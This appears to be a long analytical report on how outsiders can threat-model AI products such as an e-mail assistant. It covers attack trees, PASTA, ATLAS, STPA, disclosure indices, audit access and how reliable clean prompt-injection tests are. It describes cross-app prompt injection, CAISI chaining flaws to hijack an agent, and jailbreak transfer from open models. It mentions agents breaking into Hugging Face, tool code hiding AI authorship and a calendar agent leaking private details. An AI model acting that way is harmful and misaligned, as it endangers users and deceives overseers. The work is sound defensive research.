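*Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, says that users could not start conversations with plugins after 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April. Plugins became Actions, which have a similar structure. Actions belong to GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users and companies can publish. In October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps, which developers host as servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Some companies have adapted to each change. Zapier, which links different online services, once had a ChatGPT plugin and now directs its users to an MCP server.

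Tool descriptions like those Iqbal and colleagues read still exist after these changes, because a model still needs them to use its tools. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, took the same approach to Actions on a much larger scale. They found 119,274 GPTs, mostly through unofficial directories, and downloaded the specifications of the 4,592 Actions in them. They used a language model to sort the developers' descriptions of the data they wanted into 145 types. About a fifth of the Actions requested ten or more items of data, and some requested passwords, which OpenAI forbids. These findings cover only what the Actions request, which the researchers could read in the specifications without running the Actions.

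In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) examined all 888 apps in the ChatGPT directory on 4 May 2026, using only files that any user would receive on connecting to an app. With their own apps and six ChatGPT models, they demonstrated that one connected app can add text to a conversation that later changes how the model uses another app. In 2023, Iqbal and colleagues had listed influence over another plugin's prompts as a potential attack.

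Wang and colleagues trust OpenAI's servers and treat a malicious app developer as the attacker, as is usual in research on mobile apps, while Iqbal and colleagues also consider what the platform might do to plugins and users. An analyst who followed Wang and colleagues would leave the platform's misuse of user data out of the tree, however complete the rest was. Outside analysts have little reason to exclude the provider as a possible attacker, since many work for the people whose data it holds.

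Wang and colleagues also note that some apps compose the text they send to the model at run time, often from content on the developer's own server, so analysts can't learn that text in advance by reading the app's published files. Analysts can't always rely on tool descriptions either. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites a study of 856 MCP tools in which 56% of the descriptions failed to state the tool's purpose clearly. Analysts can instead test the servers directly, as *Exposed by Design* (2026) does for MCP servers on the public Internet, using a list of ten threat categories.

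*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorts MCP tools into classes that closely match the joint steps in the e-mail assistant's tree. Among 1,360 servers, 121 had a tool that brings in outside text, 149 had one that reads private data, and 89 had one that can send data over the network, but only two had all three. An analyst who checks servers one at a time would therefore judge nearly all of them safe from this attack, but a user who connects several may combine all three capabilities. The e-mail assistant has all three from the start, because mail brings in outside text, contains private data and can be used to send data out.

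Outsiders can also study permissions, which are another published interface. *Lost in Permissions* (2026) compares the permissions that third-party Microsoft 365 apps request with the functions they declare, and reports that many ask for access across a whole organisation when they need less. The apps do not necessarily contain AI. In an attack tree, analysts can use permissions to judge how much an attacker would gain at the end of a branch. An attacker would gain less from an assistant that can read one folder than from one that can read every mailbox in the company.

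### PASTA

Building an attack tree is one step in a longer method, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis (PASTA), which Tony Uceda Vélez and Marco Morana presented in 2015. The textbook chapter *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) describes its seven stages. The last column is our assessment of where an analysis of a commercial AI product would need insiders.

| Stage | What the team does | Need for insiders |
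|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the objectives | Lists business aims, security and legal requirements, and the data to protect | For the business aims |
| 2. Define the technical scope | Lists components, outside software they depend on, and places open to attack | For most dependencies |
| 3. Decompose the application | Works out the internal components, their data, and users' roles and permissions | Yes |
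| 4. Analyse the threats | Uses its own insight, intelligence reports and lists of known attacks | No |
| 5. Analyse the vulnerabilities | Examines the code, runs penetration tests and consults databases of known flaws | Yes, especially for the code |
| 6. Analyse the attacks | Connects threats to vulnerabilities in an attack tree | No, but gaps from stages 3 and 5 carry over |
| 7. Analyse risk and impact | Estimates the risk to the business, finds gaps in protection and plans remedies | Yes |

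The first stage matters most to an outsider because it guides all the later ones. A company's aims may include growth, low costs and staying within the law, and an outsider can only guess how it ranks them. But the outsider can start from the users' aims instead. For example, "Nobody but me reads my mail" is a clear objective that the developer doesn't need to confirm. The last stage then has to assess harm to users instead of risk to the business. These can differ a lot, since a user could lose their job over a leak that costs the company almost nothing.

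VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling* recommends using CVE data, the public records of known software flaws, for the fifth stage. One of PASTA's creators runs VerSprite. CVE records usually apply to particular versions of particular programs, so an outsider can look up the e-mail assistant's Android app if its components are identifiable, but can seldom look up the software on the provider's servers. VerSprite also concedes that a PASTA analysis with all the recommended outside data is very different from the light version a small team could manage. Most outside analysts would have to settle for the light version.

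### ATLAS and the record of past attacks

The fourth stage is the easiest for an outsider because others have already published lists of attacks. The best-known list for AI is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It groups the techniques that attackers use against AI systems by what they help the attacker achieve, and links them to recorded incidents and demonstrations by researchers.

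STRIDE's "elevation of privilege" names a kind of effect to look for. A recorded case can add the order of the steps, the access the attacker needed and the result, all of which an attack tree requires. If ATLAS includes a case in which someone used text in a document to make another company's assistant reveal data, the analyst can copy the steps into the tree as a branch and ask which would work on the e-mail assistant. The case is evidence that the technique has worked elsewhere, but not that this product has the same weakness, so the steps that depend on the product's hidden parts remain inferred or assumed.

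Such a catalogue is limited to attacks that somebody has noticed. The PASTA chapter points out that working from known threats deals with problems other people have met but misses those that arise from the system's particular design. ATLAS is also biased towards what people report. Researchers publish successful attacks on well-known chatbots because those systems are easy to reach and interesting to readers, while a company that finds an intruder in its logs may tell only the customers it has to tell. An analyst who measured risk by the number of cases would probably worry too much about attacks on the chat window and too little about the provider's stored data.

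ATLAS also doesn't describe the structure of a given product. For that reason, Infosecurity Magazine calls this kind of taxonomy insufficient on its own and pairs it with the MAESTRO layers. For an outsider, ATLAS works best late in the process, as a check on a tree already drawn from the goal. Starting from the catalogue would make it harder to think of anything it doesn't list.

### Losses without attackers

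Attack trees, PASTA and ATLAS all assume that someone wants to do harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method from industries such as aviation, also covers accidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes STPA in four stages.

The analyst first lists losses, which are outcomes the people concerned find unacceptable, and hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. For the e-mail assistant, a loss might be that the user's private affairs become known at work. A corresponding hazard is that the assistant has put private details in a message to a colleague.

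The second stage is a diagram of the control structure. A controller is any person, team, program or AI agent that gives commands. The diagram shows which controllers command which processes and what feedback they receive. Unlike a data-flow diagram, it may leave out a database that holds mail but neither gives nor receives relevant commands.

In the third stage, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, commands that would lead to a hazard in some circumstances. There are four questions to ask about each command, shown here for the assistant's command to send a message:

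- What if the assistant doesn't give it? The user asks for a reply before a deadline, and the assistant leaves it in the drafts folder.
- What if giving it causes harm? The message reveals a private appointment.
- What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? The assistant tells guests about a new meeting time before the calendar service has accepted the change.
- What if it goes on for too long or stops too soon? The assistant is still sending automatic replies a week after the user's holiday.

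*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to a system with language models that call APIs. Its checklist is slightly more detailed, with separate entries for bad timing, wrong order, actions that last too long and actions that stop early.

In the fourth stage, analysts work out loss scenarios, the chains of causes behind each unsafe command. The work grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that even a system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Mylius notes that analysts can choose to cover only the most important losses.

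Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company supervises an agent it doesn't trust, and concluded that the method can find causes that less structured approaches may miss. He worked from a description of a hypothetical deployment, so his analysis demonstrates the procedure but doesn't measure how often it finds real faults.

### A calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses an example much closer to the e-mail assistant. Its agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using three tools that list events, change events and send e-mail. In the opening case, the user enters a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting and agrees to let the agent move the meeting. The agent then e-mails a colleague and reveals what the appointment is for. There is no attacker, and each tool works as its developer intended.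 An attack tree for "read the user's mail" would have no branch for this, because the colleague wasn't trying to read anything.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA by starting with the people affected, who are the user and, indirectly, the other people at the meeting. The researchers ask what each of them values and treat a violation of that value as a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The guests value timely news, so another is a delay in hearing about a change. The researchers then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and derive two requirements. Notification e-mails must contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly notify everyone at a meeting when it changes the event.

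An outsider could have done all of this, because the steps so far require understanding what the agent is for and who depends on it, with no knowledge of its internal design. The analyst can also use the requirements as tests. For the e-mail assistant, the analyst could invite the second address to a meeting, have the assistant move the meeting, and see whether a notice arrives and what it contains.

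In the rest of their method, developers turn the requirements into precise rules about which data may reach which tool and in what order the agent may call its tools. Software outside the agent would check every call against the rules, then block it, allow it, or ask the user. To test this, the researchers modelled the system in Alloy, a language for describing systems so that a computer can check their logic. The checker quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data, but after the rules were added it found none among all the sequences up to a set length. This guarantee applies only to the model, which assumes that private data is labelled correctly. The researchers had not yet built the enforcement software for a running agent, so the result doesn't show how well it would work in practice.

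### The control loops an outsider can see

A simple control structure for the e-mail assistant has five loops. "Assistant" here means the model and the orchestrator together, since an outsider can't tell which of them makes a given decision.

| Loop | Commands | Feedback to the controller | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and assistant | Make a request; change a setting | Answers, drafts and the settings page | Commands and feedback |
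| Assistant and mailbox | Send a message | Delivery reports and new mail | Messages sent; not what the assistant learns from a failed delivery |
| Assistant and calendar | Create an event; cancel an event | Responses from the calendar service | Changes to events; not the responses |
| Filter and assistant | Block a request or answer | The text that the filter inspects | Refusals; not what the filter read |
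| Developer and assistant | Update the product; switch it off | Logs, complaints and test results | Release notes and outages; almost none of the feedback |

Only the first loop is fully visible. In the middle three, the outsider sees the effects of commands but not enough of the feedback to know what the controller believed when it gave them. If the assistant cancels the wrong meeting, the user's calendar doesn't show whether the assistant misread the request or the calendar service sent it an old list of events.

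The developer's loop is the least visible and may matter the most in a serious incident. The developer can stop a fault that affects every user, but only if someone notices it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) shows what insiders can find in such loops. It applies STPA to a class of AI-assisted safety analysis tools, with the model, the checking software and the on-call engineer among the controllers. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report e-mailed before anyone has resolved its errors. An outsider might receive the faulty report, but couldn't tell that the call was unlogged.

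The table has eight commands, so there are 8 × 4 = 32 questions at the third stage. An outsider can attempt all of them because, as Mylius explains, this stage considers only how a command could be unsafe and leaves causes and existing protections for later. An outsider who doesn't know who has the authority to switch the assistant off, or what alarms they watch, can still write down that the developer might do it too late. The outsider would need to know both to explain how the delay could happen, at the fourth stage.

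## The assumption that documentation exists and is true

The argument against outside threat modelling assumes that the standard methods need design documents. Relying on these documents means assuming that they exist, the analyst can read them, they match the running system, and somebody keeps them current. Outsiders usually cannot read a developer's design documents, but even for insiders the documents may be missing, wrong or old.

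### Where the method relies on documents

Microsoft's own practice did not require an existing diagram. *Checking Threat Modeling Data Flow Diagrams for Implementation Conformance and Security* (Abi-Antoun, Wang and Torr, 2006) describes how development teams drew the diagrams and security experts reviewed them later. Sometimes no diagram existed, but the review could still go ahead because a developer at the meeting drew one showing how they thought the system worked.

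A team needs to read other people's documents where its own software meets someone else's. When a diagram includes a part that belongs to another team in the company, the researchers advise the two teams to trade threat models, but an outside analyst has nothing comparable to trade.

Shostack describes reviewers comparing the final diagram with the final code at the end of development, when accuracy matters most. The documents also have to stay current after release. When somebody discovers an exploit in the field, a security expert has to judge its impact quickly from the threat model, which is little help if the software has changed since the model was written.

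### Comparing insiders' diagrams with the program

Abi-Antoun and his co-authors built a tool to test whether Microsoft's diagrams were true. It starts from the compiled program files and lists which functions call which others. "Match rules" then turn certain calls into parts of a diagram. For example, a call to a Windows function whose name begins with "Reg" becomes a flow to a data store called the Registry, where Windows keeps its settings. The user of the tool also groups the program's own functions into processes. The result is an "as-built" diagram, which the tool compares with the "as-designed" diagram that the developers drew. Each part falls into one of three main classes:

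- Convergent: it is in both diagrams.
- Divergent: it is in the program but not in the developers' diagram.
- Absent: it is in the developers' diagram but not in the program.

Even the diagram of Minesweeper, a small game that came with Windows, omitted two entry points, the Registry and the Game Explorer. The Game Explorer enforces parental controls, so it belonged in a threat model. Not every mismatch is an error, though. The tool also classed the game's user as absent, presumably because a list of function calls does not include people.

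A larger test involved part of an operating system under development. The person running the tool did not know the software and grouped its functions using a file that lists them. The first attempts produced 11 convergent, 44 divergent and 30 absent findings, so only 13% agreed. After an hour with the developer who had drawn the diagram, and a few e-mails with another, the researchers could explain every mismatch. Most of the problems came from the grouping and from a diagram that showed three processes where one was enough. In one more interesting discrepancy, a process saved its settings by launching a second program. This wasn't a security flaw, but the threat model should have mentioned it.

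The threat model for the third system, an implementation of the Internet's domain name service, listed program files that no longer existed. The tool produced a rough replacement diagram in a few minutes. The researchers traced an unexpected flow in the diagram to a function that Microsoft's documentation discouraged because of its security loopholes, and the developers agreed to act on the finding.

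Three systems at one company in 2006 can't show how often diagrams are wrong, although Abi-Antoun and colleagues write that many older applications had outdated threat models. The study does show that insiders can't assume their documents are accurate. Their main advantage is that they can check them. Outsiders who have the client software share part of that advantage, because the tool worked from compiled files, not source code. But they have no compiled files for the provider's servers, and the 13% is a warning about the results of such a comparison before anyone has explained how the program is organised.

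### What outsiders can read instead

Developers publish a lot about their products for customers, regulators, investors and job applicants. They write none of it for threat modelling, but most of it helps an analyst draw some part of a diagram. The table gives our assessment.

| Document | Parts of a diagram it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) | The model, filters and other protections | Usually concerns the model, not the product around it |
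| API reference | Flows between client and server, tools, data formats | Covers the interface and little behind it; the consumer app may use another one |
| Privacy policy | Logs and other data stores, retention periods, types of recipient | Often covers several products in broad wording |
| List of subprocessors (firms that handle personal data for the provider) | External entities and boundaries between companies | Seldom shows which data each firm receives |
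| Release notes | Dates of changes that users can notice | Often omit changes on the server |
| Patents | Possible designs for hidden processes | The company may never have built the design |
| Job advertisements | Types of software in use, such as a particular database | May describe plans, and give no position in the diagram |
| Bug-bounty scope (the systems on which a developer invites reports of flaws) | Domains and apps that the developer treats as its own | A system outside the scope may still be part of the product |

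Any of the first five can justify grading a part as "documented" if the wording is specific enough. A patent or a job advertisement normally only suggests a question to investigate.

Suppose the developer of the e-mail assistant publishes a list of subprocessors that includes a company known for its language models. The analyst had assumed a boundary between the developer and an outside model supplier, and the list makes that boundary much more likely. The list still doesn't show that the supplier receives the user's mail, because the developer might use the supplier's model only to answer support tickets.

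Privacy policies need the most careful reading. A false statement in one can bring legal trouble, which gives companies a reason to be accurate but an equally good reason to be vague. A developer who reserves the right to share data with "service providers" may or may not be doing so. Specific denials can also be wrong, as with the PDF Exporter plugin's claim that it collects no personal information. Agreement between two documents is weaker evidence than it seems if the same legal department wrote both.

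### How much developers disclose

Two indices measure public disclosure. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an outside analyst's needs and covers whole products. It records 45 items of information about each of 30 widely used AI agents, as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers relied on public material and correspondence with developers. They created accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but did not test the agents' behaviour. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry. An outsider's diagram needs the index's distinction between "none", for a feature the researchers confirmed was missing, and "none found", for one on which they found nothing public.

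They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). The gaps were concentrated in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries were empty (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (8%). The table shows some of the counts that matter most for a threat model.

| Public information about the agent | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Supports the Model Context Protocol for connecting tools | 20 |
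| Has a documented way to pause or stop it | 20 |
| Has a bug bounty or a programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Runs in a documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Has documented defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Has published source code for its framework or harness | 7 |
| Has a system card for the agent, not only its model | 4 |

Documents therefore often show an outsider how an agent connects to tools, but much less often show what confines it. The 21 agents without a documented sandbox may still have one. Anyone can read much of the orchestrator for the seven agents with published code, which include OpenAI Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. An analyst of these products is an outsider only to the model and the provider's servers.

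Disclosure also varied by developer. Staufer and colleagues found some disclosure on all eight safety items for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but on only one for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. For the agent builder HubSpot Breeze, they found a statement that an outside firm had carried out a penetration test, but no description of its methods or results. An analyst can cite such a statement as evidence that a test took place, but not as evidence of any particular protection.

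The other index scores companies on 100 indicators of transparency about their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. Seven companies submitted reports on their own models. The index team prepared the reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Stanford University (2025) reported that the scores formed three clusters, around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top.

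The 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, so some of the fall from 58 to 40 may reflect the new questions rather than a decline in transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions this change but still attributes large falls, such as Meta's from 60 to 31, to companies disclosing less.

In threat modelling, the index helps most with the model itself. Companies disclosed least about training data and computing power, so an outsider can rarely say who could have tampered with the training data. The new indicators on usage data and monitoring are more relevant to the questions about the e-mail assistant's logs, but even a perfect score would reveal little about an orchestrator that another company wrote. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also finds that firms selling to businesses disclose considerably more than the others,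 which leaves analysts of consumer products with less information.

Both indices count what developers disclose publicly. Judging whether those disclosures are true requires other evidence.

### Documents that the EU AI Act keeps from the public

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires some developers to write much fuller documentation than they publish. Who receives each document depends on the kind of system.

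| Document | Recipient |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model (Article 53 and Annex XI) | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for integrating such a model into a product (Article 53 and Annex XII) | Firms that build on the model |
| Summary of the content used to train it (Article 53) | The public |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system (Article 11 and Annex IV) | National authorities, on request |
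| Instructions for using a high-risk system (Article 13) | Organisations that use the system |
| Registration entry for a high-risk system (Articles 49 and 71) | The public, with exceptions |

A general-purpose model is one that can perform many tasks and that other firms can build into their products. Developers who release such a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. For models that do, Annex XI also requires, where applicable, a description of how the software components feed into each other. Annex IV requires much the same for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These descriptions contain information close to that in a data-flow diagram, but Article 78 obliges the authorities to keep what they receive confidential.

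The public gets the summary of training content, which helps analysts identify threats to the model's training but barely helps them trace the flow of a user's mail. The e-mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act may not require an architecture document for the product as a whole. If another company supplied the model, the assistant's developer would be entitled to the integration information. An analyst who builds their own product on the same model might be entitled to it too, though a contract could prevent them from publishing what they learn.

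### The Claude Code leak

A leak lets outsiders compare their reconstructions with the developer's material. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in an update of Claude Code, which runs on the customer's computer. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file led to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files. Anthropic confirmed the exposure and attributed it to human error in packaging the release. *Inside Claude Code* identifies the release as version 2.1.88, published on 30 March.

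Much of the program was already readable. Savchenko, in *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years*, examined the package that every customer downloads. Its code was compressed, with shortened variable names, but its nearly 148,000 pieces of text were in plain form, including system prompts, descriptions of tools and the names of 837 telemetry events, which are records of use that the program can send back. An outsider could have used these to diagram the orchestrator on the user's machine, many of the tools and a probable flow of telemetry. Savchenko sells a product that makes such code harder to read, so he has an interest in stressing how exposed it was. But Axios also reports that outside developers had already reverse-engineered the tool, and describes the roadmap of unreleased features as the new part.

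Outsiders had also recovered some of the text from behaviour alone. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared one internal prompt reconstructed this way with the version in the customer package and measured a similarity in meaning of 0.94 out of 1.

According to Savchenko, the leak added the developers' comments, the original names and arrangement of 1,884 files, and feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Scientific American reported that, after the leak, developers found code that removes Anthropic's names from the tool's contributions to public software projects, which makes the work look entirely human. If Savchenko is right that the program's logic was already in the package, this code may have been readable before the leak too, but gone unnoticed among half a million lines.

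The case suggests that outsiders can reconstruct client software well when the developer ships it in readable form. It is weak evidence about diagrams of hosted products, because the leaked code came from the client, which customers already had, and the provider's servers stayed closed. A better test would compare an outsider's diagram dated before 30 March with the leaked code and count the convergent, divergent and absent parts, as the Microsoft study did for insiders.

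### Silent change

Even an accurate document goes out of date, and a hosted product can change without the user installing anything. The developer of the e-mail assistant can replace the model, rewrite the system prompt or move the content filter while the app on the phone remains at version 4.2. A feature flag can also change what the installed code does. Axios reports dozens of flags in Claude Code for features that appeared finished but had not shipped. If a developer can set such flags remotely, even a thorough examination of the program could be out of date a day later.

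A reader can use the date of each observation to judge how far to discount it, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how fast findings go out of date. If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of r per month, the probability that at least one has happened after t months is

1 − e^(−rt)

If the developer makes one relevant change every six months on average, the probability of at least one such change is 15% after one month, 39% after three and 63% after six. An outsider rarely knows this rate, but can estimate it by counting the relevant changes in past release notes. This estimate is probably too low, because the developer may not have announced every change.

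The analyst also needs triggers, which are events that call for repeating part of the analysis. In the Microsoft tool, the trigger was a change in function calls. When a user accepted a mismatch as harmless, the tool saved the function calls behind it, and it marked the decision as suspicious if those calls differed in a later version. An outsider can do something similar by saving the evidence for each finding and checking later whether that evidence still holds.

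| Possible change | Sign that an outsider might notice | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A new name in the documentation, or different answers to saved prompts | Attempts at prompt injection |
| New system prompt | Different behaviour in saved tests | Tests of confirmation and refusals |
| New or moved filter | Different wording or timing of refusals | Tests of what the filter inspects |
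| New tool | A new permission request or release note | The threat list for the tool and its flows |
| New supplier | A new entry in the list of subprocessors | Boundaries between companies |
| Longer storage of logs | An edited privacy policy, if the developer edits it | Threats to stored mail |

The supplier's row has some legal support. Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for a business customer under a general authorisation to tell that customer before it adds or replaces a subprocessor. Some providers let anyone subscribe to these notices. No similar duty covers the wording of a system prompt.

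A saved test that once succeeded detects change better than one that has always failed. If the message with the invented telephone number used to alter the assistant's memory and now fails repeatedly, something in the product has probably changed. The analyst learns very little when three prompt injections fail in September and three more fail in December. The analyst should therefore save some harmless tests that succeed, even if they demonstrate no threat.

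Some changes, such as a new backup of the logs in another country, produce no sign, so only the passage of time can prompt a review. The analyst can set an expiry date for the whole threat model, after which a reader should treat its findings about hidden parts as a record of the past until somebody has checked them again.

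## The assumption that the system can be tested freely

An analyst could write a threat model of the e-mail assistant from its help pages alone, but would have to rely on the developer's claims for most of it. With access to the product, the analyst can confirm a data flow by planting a fact at one end and looking for it at the other, and can check whether a safeguard exists, such as a confirmation step before mail goes out. Testing also helps rank threats, because a weakness that looks serious on a diagram may be impossible to exploit, and one that looks minor may be easy to exploit.

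Even with generous access, testers sometimes rank threats wrongly at first. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand the architecture. The team later found two security flaws in the released product, but initially thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. An analyst with only a diagram would probably have ranked both flaws as low priority.

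Testing a system freely requires both technical access and permission. Technical access comes from an account, an API key or a copy of the app. Permission depends on the law, the contract and the other people affected. An analyst may have only one of the two. Anyone with a second e-mail address can send the assistant 3,000 hostile messages, even if the terms of service forbid it. A hired tester may have written permission to examine the orchestrator but not yet have a login.

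### The argument against black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside testers of AI systems usually have too little access. They distinguish several kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and intermediate values, and can train the model further. Grey-box access gives a limited view of these internals. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

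Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A black-box auditor learns about a system only from the inputs that the auditor chooses to try.
2. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about the rest without further assumptions.
3. Black-box access hides the system's components, so the auditor cannot study a filter separately from the model.
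4. The results can mislead, because they depend on the auditor's choice of inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.
5. A black-box auditor cannot reliably explain why the system gave an answer, and can offer little help in repairing it.
6. White-box and outside-the-box access allow methods that reduce these problems.
7. Developers can grant such access with little risk of leaks.

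They conclude that rigorous audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access, and that auditors should always state what access they had.

The evidence for the second step is that ordinary test sets have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). For the sixth step, Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with white-box access can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. An auditor who can train the model further can also look for harmful abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. For the seventh, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors, who work under confidentiality clauses.

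### Finding flaws and mapping a system

Most of this argument is about finding flaws in a model. The huge number of possible inputs, the misleading test results and the unreliable explanations all make it hard to judge how a model behaves. They matter less to someone who wants to know which components a product has and where its data goes.

The step about hidden components does concern mapping, but it is too strong as a general claim. Timing and traffic measurements have revealed caches, servers and data recipients that developers had not described. Casper and colleagues are right that an outsider can't study the components separately. The analyst of the e-mail assistant may be able to work out whether the filter reads requests or answers, but can't run 10,000 messages through the filter without the rest of the system.

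White-box access would help a threat modeller with threats inside the model, such as a backdoor planted during training, but code and design documents would be far more useful for most of the diagram. An auditor could not learn from a model's weights what the orchestrator does with the model's output, who reads the logs, or whether the provider keeps a search index of the user's mail. In Casper and colleagues' table of auditing techniques, the use of source code is available only with outside-the-box access.

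Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests can show that a failure exists. Much of a threat model consists of claims that something could go wrong, and one successful test is enough to support such a claim. Their argument applies more strongly to claims that a safeguard works.

Outsiders can sometimes use methods that require full access to a model by developing attacks on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

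*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because black-box tests give concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, work regardless of its internal design, and are easy to repeat. Such access may still be insufficient. But source code alone can't show what a particular customer gets, since it may contain features that are switched off for most customers. A test on a live account shows what that account gets.

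### Levels of access

Later work has tried to distinguish levels of access more finely. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators often get only API access, at the developer's discretion, and access to source code, training data and internal test results is "currently highly limited".

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels and matches them to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the one before. The last column lists the information that would help with a diagram.

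| Level | Access to the model | Information for a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training; filters switched on or off | System prompt, tools and permissions, design of the filters |
| AL2 | Further training, probabilities of output tokens, the filters' responses | Non-public settings for tools and data access |
| AL3 | The model's internal values, direct use of the filters | Architecture of the software around the model, including how it builds prompts and filters outside sources |

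AL1 would settle several open questions about the e-mail assistant, including where its content filter sits. But the orchestrator's architecture, which a threat modeller would ask for first, is provided only at AL3. This order makes sense for Charnock and colleagues' purpose, since they designed the levels for measuring what a model could do if misused. They also suggest that a company worried about disclosing information could offer deeper access to the model instead. That might suit someone testing a model's knowledge of biology, but it wouldn't help a threat modeller draw the diagram.

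An outside analyst has less than AL1 access and tests the product that anyone can buy. Charnock and colleagues see two technical problems with this level of access. The product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and request limits may prevent statistically significant results. A threat model of the product includes its safeguards, so only the request limits are a clear disadvantage.

The levels also specify time, with at least 20 business days for AL1. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human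 researcher's. An ordinary customer sees far less but can study the system for months.

### What a test without a finding proves

The calculation for the three failed messages to the e-mail assistant works for any number of trials. If n independent trials all fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate p is the value that satisfies this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

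The approximation holds for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 60 clean trials the bound is 3/60, so an attack that works 5% of the time remains possible.

Even if each message independently has a 5% chance of working, an attacker who can send 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one works.

Even this bound holds only if the attacker's messages resemble the analyst's, and attackers can keep rewriting a message until it works. In CAISI's tests, the flaws looked harmless until the team found the right combination, and then the attack succeeded about half the time. An analyst who had run sixty clean trials of the earlier attempts would have learned nothing about that attack. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, similarly describes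 how hard it is to learn much about a model outside the specific settings of a test.

The product may also change during the tests. If the developer replaced the model after the first 30 trials, only the other 30 apply to the current version, and the bound for that version is about 10%.

A model can answer the same message differently each time, so the analyst has to repeat each one, but repeats aren't fully independent evidence. Suppose the 60 trials were six messages sent ten times each. If the wording almost entirely determines the result, the analyst has effectively run six trials, and the bound rises to 39%. Sixty different messages would cover more wordings, but each would have only one chance to work.

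A clean trial also counts only if the analyst would have noticed a successful attack. If half of all successful attacks left no visible trace, perhaps because they changed a memory that the settings page doesn't list, 60 apparently clean trials would put an upper bound of about 10% on the true success rate, instead of 5%.

More trials lower the bound, but slowly. Getting it down to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials, or 75 days of testing on an account limited to 40 messages a day. If relevant changes happen once every six months on average, there is a 34% chance of at least one before the analyst finishes.

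### The limits of permission

A customer's permission to test depends first on the terms of service, which often forbid the work an outside threat modeller wants to do. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have barred users from trying to discover the underlying components of its services and from bypassing rate limits or protective measures. Read literally, the ban on discovering components could cover much of what an analyst must infer to diagram the system.

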